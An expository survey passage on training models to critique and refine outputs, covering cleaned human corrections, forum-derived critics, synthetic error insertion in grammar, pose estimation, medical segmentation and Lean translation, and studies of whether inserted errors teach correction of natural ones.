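Mita, Kiyono and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Refinement Strategy for Noise Reduction in Grammatical Error Correction*, had an expert review 300 corrected sentences from each of three collections of learner English. The expert's changes amounted to between 35 and 42 words per 100. This rate overstates the number of errors, because the expert also rewrote some acceptable sentences to sound more natural.

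Deleting the bad examples can make the trained model worse. One of the collections, EFCamDat, has 2.3 million sentence pairs. Removing every pair whose corrected sentence still seemed to contain an error discarded 45% of the data, and the trained model's score on CoNLL-2014 fell from 40.3 to 26.5. A sentence with one remaining error may also contain several good corrections, which are lost when the pair is deleted.

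Mita and colleagues instead repaired the corrections:

1. Train a corrector on the noisy data.
2. Run it on the human corrections, not the learners' original sentences, to fix what the annotators missed.
3. Keep the new version only if a language model, GPT-2, finds it at least as probable as the old one.
4. Pair each original sentence with its improved correction, and train a new corrector.

This works because annotators are inconsistent. If most of them change "discuss about" to "discuss" and a few overlook it, the first corrector learns to make the change and applies it everywhere. If most overlook it, the corrector learns to leave the mistake in, and the third step is meant to catch these cases.

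The method raised the EFCamDat score from 40.3 to 48.4. On all three collections combined, the score rose from 56.1 to 58.8, mainly because the new model corrected 49% of errors instead of 39%. Its changes were right about as often as before. This suggests that the first model had learned from the missed errors to leave mistakes uncorrected.

In a manual check of 500 replaced corrections, 74% of the new versions were acceptable, but 10% changed the meaning and 9% added unnecessary information. The method is therefore riskier for tasks other than grammar correction. GPT-2 scores fluency, but a fluent sentence can still contain the wrong date or dose.

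### Shepherd, a critic trained on forum replies

Forum replies that object to an answer without giving a corrected one are enough to train a critic. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues at Meta, 2023) collected questions, answers and replies from the Stack Exchange network and 16 Reddit communities.

Many replies are jokes or further questions, so the researchers looked for replies containing phrases like "beg to differ", and for answers that their writers edited after the reply. They then used votes as a rough test of whether the critic was right. A reply alleging an error had to score above 2 and higher than the answer. One reply that made it into the training data begins "You are obviously wrong, because IE9 is supposed to support CSS3 too".

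The researchers also paid experts $8 per example to write feedback on candidate answers, most of them written by models. The experts could see the correct answer as they wrote. This added 1,317 usable examples, bringing the total to about 8,000. The trained critic had only 7 billion parameters, but human evaluators rated its feedback about as good as ChatGPT's at the time. More of its critiques were very helpful, but it also misjudged more answers than ChatGPT did.

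Wang, Yu and colleagues found the forum feedback more varied and informative than the experts' feedback, but less formal. Adding expert examples to the full set of forum data improved the critic, as rated by GPT-4 on a test built from 52 Reddit questions. The experiment varied only the number of expert examples, so it doesn't show how many forum replies would match the benefit of one paid expert example.

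### LLMRefine, a critic trained on translation evaluations

Organisers of translation competitions compare systems by paying professionals to mark errors in their translations. *LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) reused about 52,500 of these marked translations to train a model that lists the location, type and severity of each error. It also trained a similar model for question answering on the QA-Feedback marks, and another for summarisation on critiques that Saunders and colleagues had collected.

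Only this error-marking model needed training. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the first attempt and revised it after receiving the list of errors. The table shows results after one revision. The translation scores come from MetricX, an automatic quality measure, and the other scores measure overlap with a reference text.

| Task | First attempt | Told only to improve it | Told whether it has errors | Given the marked errors |
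|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, 2022 test | 75.3 | 75.6 | 75.7 | 75.9 |
| English to German, 2022 test | 83.1 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| Question answering | 17.6 | 19.2 | 21.6 | 26.1 |
| Summarisation | 28.7 | 28.8 | 29.1 | 30.5 |

The translation gains are small partly because the error-marking model found nothing wrong with most first attempts. On the Chinese translations it flagged, the score rose from 66.1 to 68.8. For flagged German translations, human evaluators preferred the revision 38% of the time and the first attempt 16%.

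Xu and colleagues also compared the model's marks with human ones as feedback for the refiner. The model's marks raised translation scores by an average of 2.8 points for Chinese to English and 2.2 for English to German, only 0.3 and 0.2 points less than human marks did. This is surprising because in a separate test the model found just 31% and 21% of the text that people had marked as wrong. Perhaps the refiner also fixes problems near a marked phrase, or the exact boundaries of the marks matter little.

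Repeating the cycle helped further. The best method accepted a revision with probability

p = min(1, exp((s_new − s_old) / (nT)))

where s is the quality score computed from the marked errors, n is a constant and T falls with each round. Better revisions always pass. Worse ones sometimes pass in early rounds, which lets the search escape from a version that no single edit would improve.

### Permission to use the records

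People who corrected a stranger's grammar or answered a forum question may not have expected their work to train a commercial model. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange license contributions for reuse under conditions such as attribution, while the terms for public code vary by project. Edits made inside products may contain medical details or business secrets, so the company needs a legal basis for using them and a way to remove identifying information. Privacy also makes results harder to check. Jeong and colleagues could release only simulated edits, and the fuller version of Lang-8 that Mita and colleagues used isn't public.

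## Inserting errors into correct outputs

Correct outputs, such as published articles, programs that pass their tests and scans labelled by specialists, are much easier to find than records of people correcting errors. A developer can turn a correct output into training data by inserting errors into a copy and keeping the original as the target.

### The method

The procedure is much the same in every field:

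1. Take an input x and a correct output, which will serve as the target y1.
2. Draw the number of errors, then a type and a place for each one.
3. Apply the errors to y1 to get the damaged version y0.
4. Check that y0 is really wrong and still looks like something a model might produce.
5. Store (x, y0, f, y1), where f holds the type and place of each error, often with a sentence describing it.

A rule, a model or a person can insert the errors. OpenAI, for example, paid contractors to insert bugs. Suppose a program takes a correct version of the Apollo 11 answer, draws the error type "wrong date", and changes 20 July to 24 July. The program records the location and the original wording, so no one has to label the error by hand, but any mistake already in the original stays in the training target.

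The damaged answer also contains a clue that an answer with a natural error might not. Its last sentence still gives the trip's length as four days, so a refiner can find the wrong date by counting from 16 July. A model that had learned the wrong date would probably have written "eight days" as well.

The designer has five main decisions to make:

| Decision | Example for the Apollo answer | What can go wrong |
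|---|---|---|
| Types | Wrong dates and wrong names | The refiner gets no practice on types the designer left out |
| Frequencies | Twice as many wrong dates as wrong names | The refiner changes correct dates because dates were so often wrong in training |
| Severity | 21 July or 3 March | Large errors are too easy to find |
| Number per item | One wrong date, or a wrong date and a wrong name | A refiner that has seen only single errors misses the second one |
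| Share left intact | One answer in four | With no intact answers, the refiner learns that every attempt needs a change |

### Body joints

Fieraru and colleagues made these decisions by hand for their pose refiner. They scaled each photograph so that the person was 340 pixels tall, then damaged the correct joint positions with four rules:

- Shift each joint in a random direction, by up to 25 pixels in 90% of cases and by 25 to 125 pixels in the rest.
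- Switch a left joint with its right counterpart, with a 10% chance for each pair.
- Replace a joint with a similar joint of another person, with a 30% chance if there is one within 75 pixels.
- Delete a joint, with a 30% chance.

The rules imitate common mistakes of pose-estimation models, but the probabilities are not measurements. Moon, Chang and Lee (2018), in *PoseFix*, used measured frequencies instead. They took them from Ronchi and Perona (2017), in *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation*, who had compared the output of the two best systems in a 2016 competition with joint positions marked by people. The comparison uses a similarity score:

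ks = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance in pixels between the predicted and the true position. The tolerance σ grows with the size of the person in the image and is larger for joints that people find hard to place exactly, such as hips. A score of 0.85 or more counts as good because 0.85 corresponds to about how much human annotators disagree. A score below 0.5 means the prediction isn't near the right joint.

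Solving for the distance gives d = σ√(2 ln(1/ks)). If σ is 10 pixels, a score of 0.85 corresponds to 5.7 pixels, 0.5 to 11.8 pixels and 0.1 to 21.5 pixels. Suppose a person's left wrist is at (100, 100) and their right wrist at (160, 100), while the left wrist of someone else of the same size is at (100, 180). PoseFix would damage the first wrist like this:

| Type | How to make it | Possible result |
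|---|---|---|
| Good | Move the joint by less than 5.7 pixels | (103, 100) |
| Jitter | Move it by 5.7 to 11.8 pixels | (108, 100) |
| Inversion | Start from the same person's right wrist and add jitter | (168, 100) |
| Swap | Start from the other person's wrist and add jitter | (108, 180) |
| Miss | Move 11.8 to 21.5 pixels from one of these wrists, staying at least 11.8 from all of them | (85, 100) |

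Ronchi and Perona found that about 75% of the joints were good in both systems. Jitter was the most common error but did little harm, while misses lowered the competition's score the most. The two systems worked very differently but had similar error distributions, so Moon and colleagues expected a refiner trained on errors inserted at those frequencies to work with other systems. They varied the error probabilities by joint, by the number of visible joints and by how much people overlapped in the image.

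The refiner improved every pose estimator they tried, without being retrained for each one. On COCO, a standard benchmark, the weakest estimator's score rose from 56.6 to 63.9 and the strongest's from 71.1 to 73.6. To test whether the gains came from the refiner's architecture, they also trained an ordinary pose estimator with the same design. It scored 66.3 alone and 69.5 with the refiner.

Moon and colleagues then compared inserted errors with natural ones. They attached a refinement network of the same design to one estimator and trained it on that estimator's own output. This network raised the score by 0.4 points, while the refiner trained on inserted errors raised it by 2.4. They believe the attached network overfitted to the estimator's output. Another possible reason for the smaller gain is that the estimator had already learned the training images, so it made fewer and smaller mistakes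 on them than on new ones.

On PoseTrack 2018, a benchmark of people in videos, the refiner with hand-set probabilities raised the score from 70.4 to 70.6, while PoseFix raised it to 75.0. It is unclear how much of PoseFix's larger gain came from the measured frequencies, because the two networks also differ in design. In a separate test, a version of PoseFix that produced blurred joint positions instead of exact ones did not improve the poses.

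### Airways and blood vessels

Errors in marking a medical scan can have a more complicated shape. *Label Refinement Network from Synthetic Error Augmentation for Medical Image Segmentation* (Chen, Garcia-Uceda and colleagues, 2022) covers images in which a model has to mark all the airways in the lungs or all the blood vessels in the brain, both of which form branching trees. The usual model, a U-Net, tends to miss the ends of small branches and leave gaps in others.

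For the airways, the researchers imitated both errors by erasing parts of correct segmentations. To shorten an end branch, they erased everything from a random point in its first half to the tip. To make a gap, they erased at least 10 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) somewhere along a branch. A branch's chance of getting a gap was proportional to the number of forks between it and the windpipe. For the vessels, they made only gaps, up to six in a long segment and up to two in a short one.

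The share of damaged branches varied at random from example to example, between zero and a maximum. The researchers had only 20 annotated chest scans for training, but they could damage each one at random to make any number of different versions.

The damaged segmentations still didn't look like U-Net output. They had smooth edges because they came from corrected labels, while real output is rougher. A refiner trained on the smooth versions might not work on the rough ones. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to change their appearance, with two objectives:

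- A third network, the discriminator, should be unable to tell the altered segmentations from real U-Net output.
- The altered segmentation should still overlap closely with the damaged one, so that the gaps stay where they are.

The refiner then trained on an equal mix of these altered segmentations and real U-Net output, always with the correct segmentation as the target. In the table, overlap is the Dice coefficient (twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes), and completeness is the share of the tree's true length that the model found.

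| Refiner's training data | Airways: overlap | Completeness | Gaps | Vessels: overlap | Completeness | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refiner, U-Net alone | 0.76 | 0.74 | 95.7 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 106.7 |
| Real output only | 0.76 | 0.74 | 94.9 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 82.1 |
| With errors inserted into real output | 0.77 | 0.73 | 94.9 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 69.9 |
| With errors inserted into correct labels | 0.79 | 0.73 | 93.5 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 64.9 |
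| The same, with altered appearance | 0.79 | 0.75 | 91.6 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 46.6 |

The full method removed 56% of the gaps in the vessels but only 4% of those in the airways. For both organs, completeness improved clearly only after the appearance network was added. The refiner marked slightly less tissue by mistake than the U-Net did, so it didn't get these results by marking more tissue indiscriminately. The vessel results are less certain because the test set had only two complete brain scans and 20 small cubes from other scans.

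Inserting errors into real output helped less than inserting them into correct labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that the real output was already too incomplete for more errors to be useful. But the originals don't have to be perfect. They ran their finished method on 113 unlabelled chest scans, treated the results as correct, inserted errors into them and trained a new refiner. Overlap for the airways rose from 0.79 to 0.81.

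Fairly heavy damage worked best. For the airways, results peaked when up to about 75% of the end branches could be damaged. A developer can find such a setting by testing on a few real outputs, but someone still has to study the model's errors and write new rules for each organ. The rules also only delete structures. Chen and colleagues ignored false branches because they were rare and easy to remove by other means.

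### Random noise and learned errors in text

Rules for language are harder to write, because how likely a mistake is depends on the sentence. *MixEdit* (2023), a study of grammar correction, distinguishes three approaches. Direct noise deletes, inserts or masks words at random. Pattern noise inserts mistakes from a collection of human corrections into new sentences. Back-translation trains a model on human corrections in reverse, so that it turns correct sentences into faulty ones.

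In *An Empirical Study of Incorporating Pseudo Data into Grammatical Error Correction*, Kiyono, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) compared direct noise with back-translation. Their direct noise replaced half of all words with a blank and left only 20% unchanged. They had about 560,000 real sentence pairs and added artificial ones made from Wikipedia. The scores are F0.5, which combines precision (the share of the model's changes that are right) and recall (the share of errors it corrects), with more weight on precision.

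| Training data | Direct noise | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| 1.4 million artificial pairs mixed with the real ones | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| 1.4 million artificial pairs first, then the real ones | 38.5 | 41.1 |
| 14 million artificial pairs first, then the real ones | 42.0 | 44.5 |

Back-translation was better when the model trained on the artificial pairs first. Mixing 14 million back-translated pairs with the real ones gave a score of only 40.3, probably because the real ones made up such a small part of the mixture. Training on the 14 million pairs first gave 44.5, and using 70 million instead raised the score by just 1.4 points, to 45.9.

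Learned errors were also better with a newer model and far fewer human corrections. Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024), in *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, an open language model, to insert errors in three languages. They had 8,935 human-corrected sentences for Estonian, 31,038 for Ukrainian and 19,237 for German. For each language they damaged a million sentences, trained a corrector on them and then trained it further on the human corrections. These are the F0.5 scores:

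| Training data | Estonian | Ukrainian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human corrections only | 67.5 | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| Random noise first | 68.1 | 72.9 | 75.9 |
| Learned errors first | 70.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |

The gains are modest, at 2.0 to 2.4 points for learned errors and 0.6 to 1.5 for noise. Learned errors also require some human corrections, and a type of mistake missing from those corrections will probably be missing from the generated errors too.

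Pattern noise has the same limitation, but it guarantees that each mistake is one that somebody has made. *Improving Grammatical Error Correction via Contextual Data Augmentation* (2024) extracted about 677,000 error patterns from the Lang-8 collection of learners' corrections. A language model then writes a new sentence around a pattern, which avoids having to search for a sentence where it fits.

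A strong language model can also insert errors without any training for the task. Zhang, Xu and colleagues at Google used one this way to improve text correction on phones (*Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, 2025). Their prompt told the model to act as an English teacher and asked which mistakes students would make in a given sentence. The model then added those mistakes, described them, and corrected the resulting sentence. One sentence with added errors was "Yesterday I went to a store that have nice furnitures." A separate program added typing errors, such as letters in the wrong order.

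The researchers kept an example only if the model's correction matched the original sentence exactly, which removed about 40% of the data. When the two differ, it is often because the inserted errors destroyed information or because several corrections are good, so the original isn't a fair target. But the check also removes fixable errors that the model fails to correct, which makes the remaining data easier. This matters less here because Google used a large model, Gemini Ultra, to make data for a much smaller one, Gemini Nano.

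The final dataset had 1.2 million pairs. More than 80% of the examples contained two or three grammar errors, and 52% of the errors involved verbs. Zhang and colleagues found that scores on their older artificial test data didn't match how models performed with real users. They therefore gave more weight to sentences that resembled what people type on phones, as judged by a small language model trained on users' text with privacy protections. Training on the new data first, then on a mixture of old and new, improved the main measures in live tests, such as how often users accept a correction, by 2.5% to 7.2%.

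### Turning error types into feedback

So far, the inserted errors have mostly trained models to produce y1. The record of each error can also train a critic to produce f. *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) creates the feedback for this training from a template for each error type, filling in the error's location.

One of their tasks was to turn a word problem into equations. Suppose a shop has 5 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 8 pencils. The correct equations for the number left are #0 = 5 × 12 and #1 = #0 − 8. The rules could damage them in these ways:

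| Error type | Damaged equations | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect number | #0 = 5 × 12, #1 = #0 − 12 | The second number in #1 is incorrect. |
| Incorrect operator | #0 = 5 + 12, #1 = #0 − 8 | The operator in #0 is incorrect. |
| Missing operator | #0 = 5 × 12 | An operator is missing. |

The feedback locates the error but leaves the refiner to work out the correction. The moral judgement task has no equation to alter, so the researchers reversed the meaning of the opening words, for example changing "You shouldn't" to "It's good". They then used a template to flag the contradiction.

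On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, a small model wrote the correct equations 34.1% of the time after ordinary training. A model of the same size trained to use feedback reached 47.2% with the critic and 39.8% without it. The critic had only 220 million parameters, but it also helped the much larger GPT-3.5, whose share of correct answers rose from 67.1% to 70.6%. When GPT-3.5 criticised its own answers instead, it reached 67.6%.

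Paul and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write the faulty equations. Training the critic on those gave a score of 44.1%, somewhat worse than the 47.2% when simple rules produced the errors. With perfect feedback the score was 66.0%, although that test allowed three rounds of revision instead of one. The critic therefore seems to have been the main weakness. It failed on equations with several mistakes, perhaps because its training examples each described a single error.

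### FormalRx, a current example

Simple rules work less well when outputs can be wrong in many subtle ways. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied translating mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean rejects badly formed statements, but it can't check whether a well-formed one means the same as the original. The researchers reviewed about 2,000 faulty translations and sorted the errors into 28 types. They then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, insert errors of these types into correct translations.

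| Stage | Statements | What the stage removes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs of text and Lean code | 17,825 | |
| Damaged versions, about four per pair | 70,832 | |
| After compilation | 56,673 | Code that Lean rejects |
| After the label check | 52,521 | Errors that don't clearly belong to one type |

One of the original statements concerns the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Changing one letter in its Lean code, from "Icc" to "Ico", excludes 50. The damaged statement compiles but describes a different problem, which is the kind of error the researchers wanted to keep. They discarded code that failed to compile because Lean already catches those errors. But most of the failures came from outdated code or conflicts with Lean's library, so the 20% loss is a poor measure of how well Claude inserted errors.

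For the label check, Claude compared each damaged statement with the original and classified the error again. In one case it had changed "if and only if" to "implies" and labelled this a wrong conclusion, but during the check it relabelled the error as a misused logical connective. Since the same model did both jobs, it may have repeated some of its own mistakes. Experts judged 78.3% of a sample of inserted errors to be correct, and 86.2% of a sample of checked labels. In a more limited inspection of 200 examples, 98% had the right label.

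The researchers added the unaltered originals, so about a quarter of the examples contained no error. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 56,287 examples and kept 7,030 for testing. The table compares the trained model with the same model before training and with the strongest general model they tested. The first two rows show F1 scores, which balance false alarms against missed errors, and the other rows show the share of correct answers.

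| Task | Before training | FormalRx | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the translation faulty? | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Which type of error is it? | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Where is it? | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| What is the correct version? | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because three-quarters of the test statements are faulty and a model that always answered "faulty" would score 0.86. The training made a much bigger difference to naming, locating and correcting errors. Claude was not trained on these 28 types, which explains at least part of its lower score in the second row.

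For comparison, Wang, Huang and colleagues damaged the same originals with six simple rules, such as changing a constant or turning an equality into an inequality. A model trained on those examples found only 5% of the faulty translations, with an F1 score of 0.10. The comparison favours FormalRx, because its test errors came from the same process as its training errors. In REFINER, rules had done slightly better than a language model. Rules can cover most of the few ways an equation with three numbers can go wrong, but a theorem can go wrong in many more.

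The researchers also used FormalRx to guide a separate translation model on 100 problems. The model made eight attempts at each problem and initially solved 42. FormalRx's feedback, which gave the type of error, its location and a suggested correction, raised the total to 49 after two rounds of revision. Feedback from another system that only marked translations as wrong raised it to 44 after three rounds.

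FormalRx did worse on natural errors than on inserted ones. On ConsistencyCheck, a set of real translation errors found by experts, it scored 0.60 for detecting faulty translations, compared with 0.57 for the same model before training and 0.74 for GPT-5-mini. On a second set, it did no better than before training. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that the proportion of faulty statements in both sets differs from that in the training data, and that the second set contains unreliable labels. These problems may explain part of the drop, but inserted errors have also worked poorly for training language models to correct their own answers.

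## Whether inserted errors prepare a model for real ones

A refiner that can fix inserted errors is only useful if it can also fix natural ones. Two experiments with language models gave opposite results. In one, small models learned to notice most inserted errors but missed many natural ones. In the other, OpenAI trained a critic mostly on bugs that people had inserted into code, and it was also good at finding natural bugs.

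### Multiplication and Sudoku

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) borrowed an idea from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on good driving can drift towards the edge of its lane, because it has had no practice at getting back. One team solved this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back to the centre. Wu and colleagues tested whether inserted errors could give similar practice to language models that solve problems in written steps. If so, developers could avoid some of the expense of reinforcement learning.

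The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving Sudoku puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid. A program can write a perfect step-by-step solution to either. To insert an error, the researchers replaced one correct step with three:

1. A wrong version of the step.
2. The sentence "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. The original, correct step.

For 1234 × 5678, one of the steps is 9872 + 86380 = 96252. The ten-thousands column adds up to 9, including the carried digit, and treating it as 10 gives the wrong sum, 106252. The model reads this wrong step during training but doesn't learn to produce it, because only the admission of the error and the correction count towards the training objective. In the training data, 80% of the solutions were entirely correct and 20% contained one to four errors at random places.

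To make the errors realistic, the researchers first trained models on correct solutions only and studied the mistakes those models made. Half of the errors inserted into additions were carrying mistakes, and most of the others changed one or two digits. In Sudoku, inserting only illegal moves did not teach the models to correct anything, so half of the errors the researchers inserted were guesses, meaning numbers placed in squares that could still hold a different one.

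They then checked how well the inserted errors covered the natural ones. For each of three models, they took 100 multiplication solutions with a natural error, went back to just before the error, and used their rules to generate 10,000 wrong versions of that step. These versions included the model's exact error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma 3 and 96.0% for Llama 3.2. For 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, the rules produced that exact step more than 15% of the time.

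To test the trained models, the researchers cut a solution off straight after its first error and let the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next step acknowledged a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The natural errors came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
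|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

The training also did little to improve the models' final answers. In multiplication, accuracy was less than 5 points higher than after training on correct solutions only. In Sudoku, it was about 10 points higher for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and no higher for Gemma 3.

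### Why coverage was not enough

The models may have failed because they couldn't check their own work. Checking a step in a multiplication is about as hard as doing it, so a model that gets the step wrong may also get the check wrong. Wu and colleagues added Sudoku to test this, since anyone can check a move against the numbers already on the grid. Accuracy improved more in Sudoku for two of the three models, but Qwen2.5 still recognised only 8% of its natural errors there, so the difficulty of checking explains at most part of the failure.

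The researchers think the problem is context, because a model's own errors occur at the steps it finds difficult. If a model gets one step in 50 wrong, rules that pick a step at random will place 98% of the inserted errors at steps the model would have got right. The model can probably spot those errors just by comparing the written result with the one it would have produced. It can't spot its own errors this way, because it produced the wrong result itself.

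The researchers ran the coverage check only at steps where a model had already failed, so it could not reveal this problem. It showed that the rules could produce the right error at such steps, but not how often the rules inserted errors there during training.

The models' behavior after they acknowledged a mistake fits this explanation. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original wrong step. Adding randomness to its word choice made little difference, which suggests that the model still gave the wrong step the highest probability.

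*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap. The models were trained from scratch on computer-generated school maths problems, and their most common mistake was to start calculating a quantity before knowing the values it depended on. A small detector attached to the model could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate, but it was right only about 60% of the time on the mistakes the model actually made. The researchers take the 60% as evidence that the model often "regrets" its mistakes. That may be true, but the detector's score on all possible errors was clearly a poor guide to its score on natural ones.

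### CriticGPT

OpenAI used inserted errors in a different way to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that comments on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes the procedure:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
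4. The contractor compares four critiques of the code, three written by models and one based on their own description, and rates each on several scales from 1 to 7.
5. OpenAI trains a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then uses reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well.

OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the third step, but the step still made the bugs noticeably harder to find. OpenAI twice replaced the critic used for this check, so that contractors had to keep finding bugs that newer critics missed. Most of the training code contained inserted bugs, though some was unmodified.

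Critiques of code are much easier to rate when the rater already knows about a bug in it. Suppose a program should open files only from the folder "/safedir", and a contractor changes it to accept any path that starts with those characters. The program will now also open files from "/safedir-old". A rater who knows this can quickly see whether a critique describes the bug. Otherwise, the rater has to check every claim in the critique and also look for serious bugs it omits.

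Raters agreed more on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on any other quality, such as whether it contained trivial complaints. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of the bug. The inserted bugs therefore gave the critic errors to find and also improved the reward signal by making the ratings more consistent.

CriticGPT's advantage was smaller on natural bugs than on inserted ones, but still clear. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 62.8% of the time for natural bugs. For natural bugs, they also preferred its critiques to ordinary ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. The comparison with ChatGPT is better evidence that the training transferred, because a GPT-4-class model might have beaten the contractors without that training. But a person had already found all the natural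 bugs in ChatGPT's answers, so they were easier to spot than the inserted bugs, and less severe.

OpenAI also trained critics on ratings of unmodified code alone. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that less consistent ratings produced a worse reward model. GPT-4 judged the critics in this test, and the paper gives no human ratings for comparison.

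The critic was also useful outside code. OpenAI gave it "flawless" ChatGPT answers, most of them to non-programming tasks, and reviewers confirmed a substantial problem in 24% of the answers it flagged.

But CriticGPT also had problems that inserted bugs may have caused or failed to prevent. During training it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It also invented bugs and made trivial complaints more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques found more real bugs but made more false claims. To control this, OpenAI generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

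reward-model score + c × number of quoted passages

where each quoted passage comes with a comment about a possible bug. Raising c produces longer critiques. People who edited the critic's comments made fewer false claims than the critic alone and found about as many bugs.

CriticGPT did worse in a test on competition programming. Its critiques did not significantly help contractors who had 20 minutes to decide which of two ChatGPT programs was correct. These bugs were natural but unusually hard, because the problems were so difficult that OpenAI had sampled many solutions to find correct ones. CriticGPT's success therefore applies to natural bugs that a reviewer could be expected to find, and may not extend much further.

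### When natural errors don't match either

Replacing inserted errors with natural ones doesn't necessarily prepare a model to correct its own errors. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt maths problems, paired its wrong solutions with correct ones, and fine-tuned the same model on these pairs, a method they call Pair-SFT. As training went on, the model got better at correcting solutions written by its original version and worse at correcting its own new ones. The training errors were natural, but they came from the original version of the model and so were no longer on-policy.

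In the same paper, Pair-SFT raised the share of successful repairs from 47.3% to 59.8% on programs written by another model, PaLM 2. When the Pair-SFT model tried to improve its own programs on a different benchmark, its score fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second. Old errors can therefore be good training data for a separate refiner that repairs another model's work, even if they are bad data for self-correction.

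Kumar and colleagues also found a second problem, which they call behaviour collapse: the model learns to write a good first answer and then change almost nothing. Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning to address both problems. These are its results on maths:

| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
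| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with added pairs of two correct answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are percentages of all problems. Pair-SFT mainly taught the model to stop making right answers wrong, and barely improved its ability to fix wrong ones. Adding pairs in which both answers were correct made the model edit so rarely that it no longer fixed anything. Developers often include intact examples to discourage needless edits, so they should check that the refiner still corrects errors.

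SCoRe trains the model on its own current attempts, in two stages. The first stage rewards correct second attempts while a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. This stops the model from raising its score just by writing better first answers. The second stage rewards both attempts, and the reward for the second attempt is

r2 + α(r2 − r1)

where r1 and r2 are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. Fixing a wrong answer earns 1 + α, keeping a right one earns 1, and leaving a wrong one uncorrected earns nothing. Spoiling a right answer costs α. Without the α term, the improvement between the two attempts shrank from 4.4 points to 2.6.

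SCoRe needs no human-marked errors, but it does need a way to check every answer during training, such as a known solution or a set of tests. Its gain from correction on maths was modest. It led Pair-SFT by 10 points on the second attempt, but most of that lead was already there on the first.

### Why the results differ

The multiplication experiment and CriticGPT differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Other studies have tested some of the possible explanations separately.

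One is that CriticGPT reviewed another model's work, while the small models had to interrupt their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's answer / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own answer. The average was 0.645 across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering. The blind spot was small or absent in models that do. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models were often able to correct the error but didn't.

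Training on examples of correction also helped. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 pieces of reasoning written by models that often correct themselves. In a test on school maths, the fine-tuned model reached the right answer 55.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 36.3% when it was in its own answer. The blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.35, down from 0.97. Over 98% of the training examples were not about maths, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

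However, these figures come from errors that Tsui inserted into the answers. When a user's message contained errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A separate reviewer might therefore catch few natural errors if it is a copy of the model that made them.

A separate model can also fail because its training errors were unrealistic. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained a detector on Python code in which a program had replaced one variable with another at random. The detector was almost perfect on new bugs inserted in the same way, but its recall fell by 56% on real bugs from GitHub. When the researchers added a realistic amount of correct code, only 3% of its warnings were right.

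The figure is low partly because bugs are rare. Suppose one function in 2,000 has a bug, and a detector finds 44% of the bugs but also flags 1% of the correct functions. In 200,000 functions it will find 44 of the 100 bugs and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so about 2% of its warnings will be right. A developer who tests on equal numbers of correct and faulty functions won't notice this. The pose refiner PoseFix did transfer well from inserted errors, but nearly every pose it received had something to improve.

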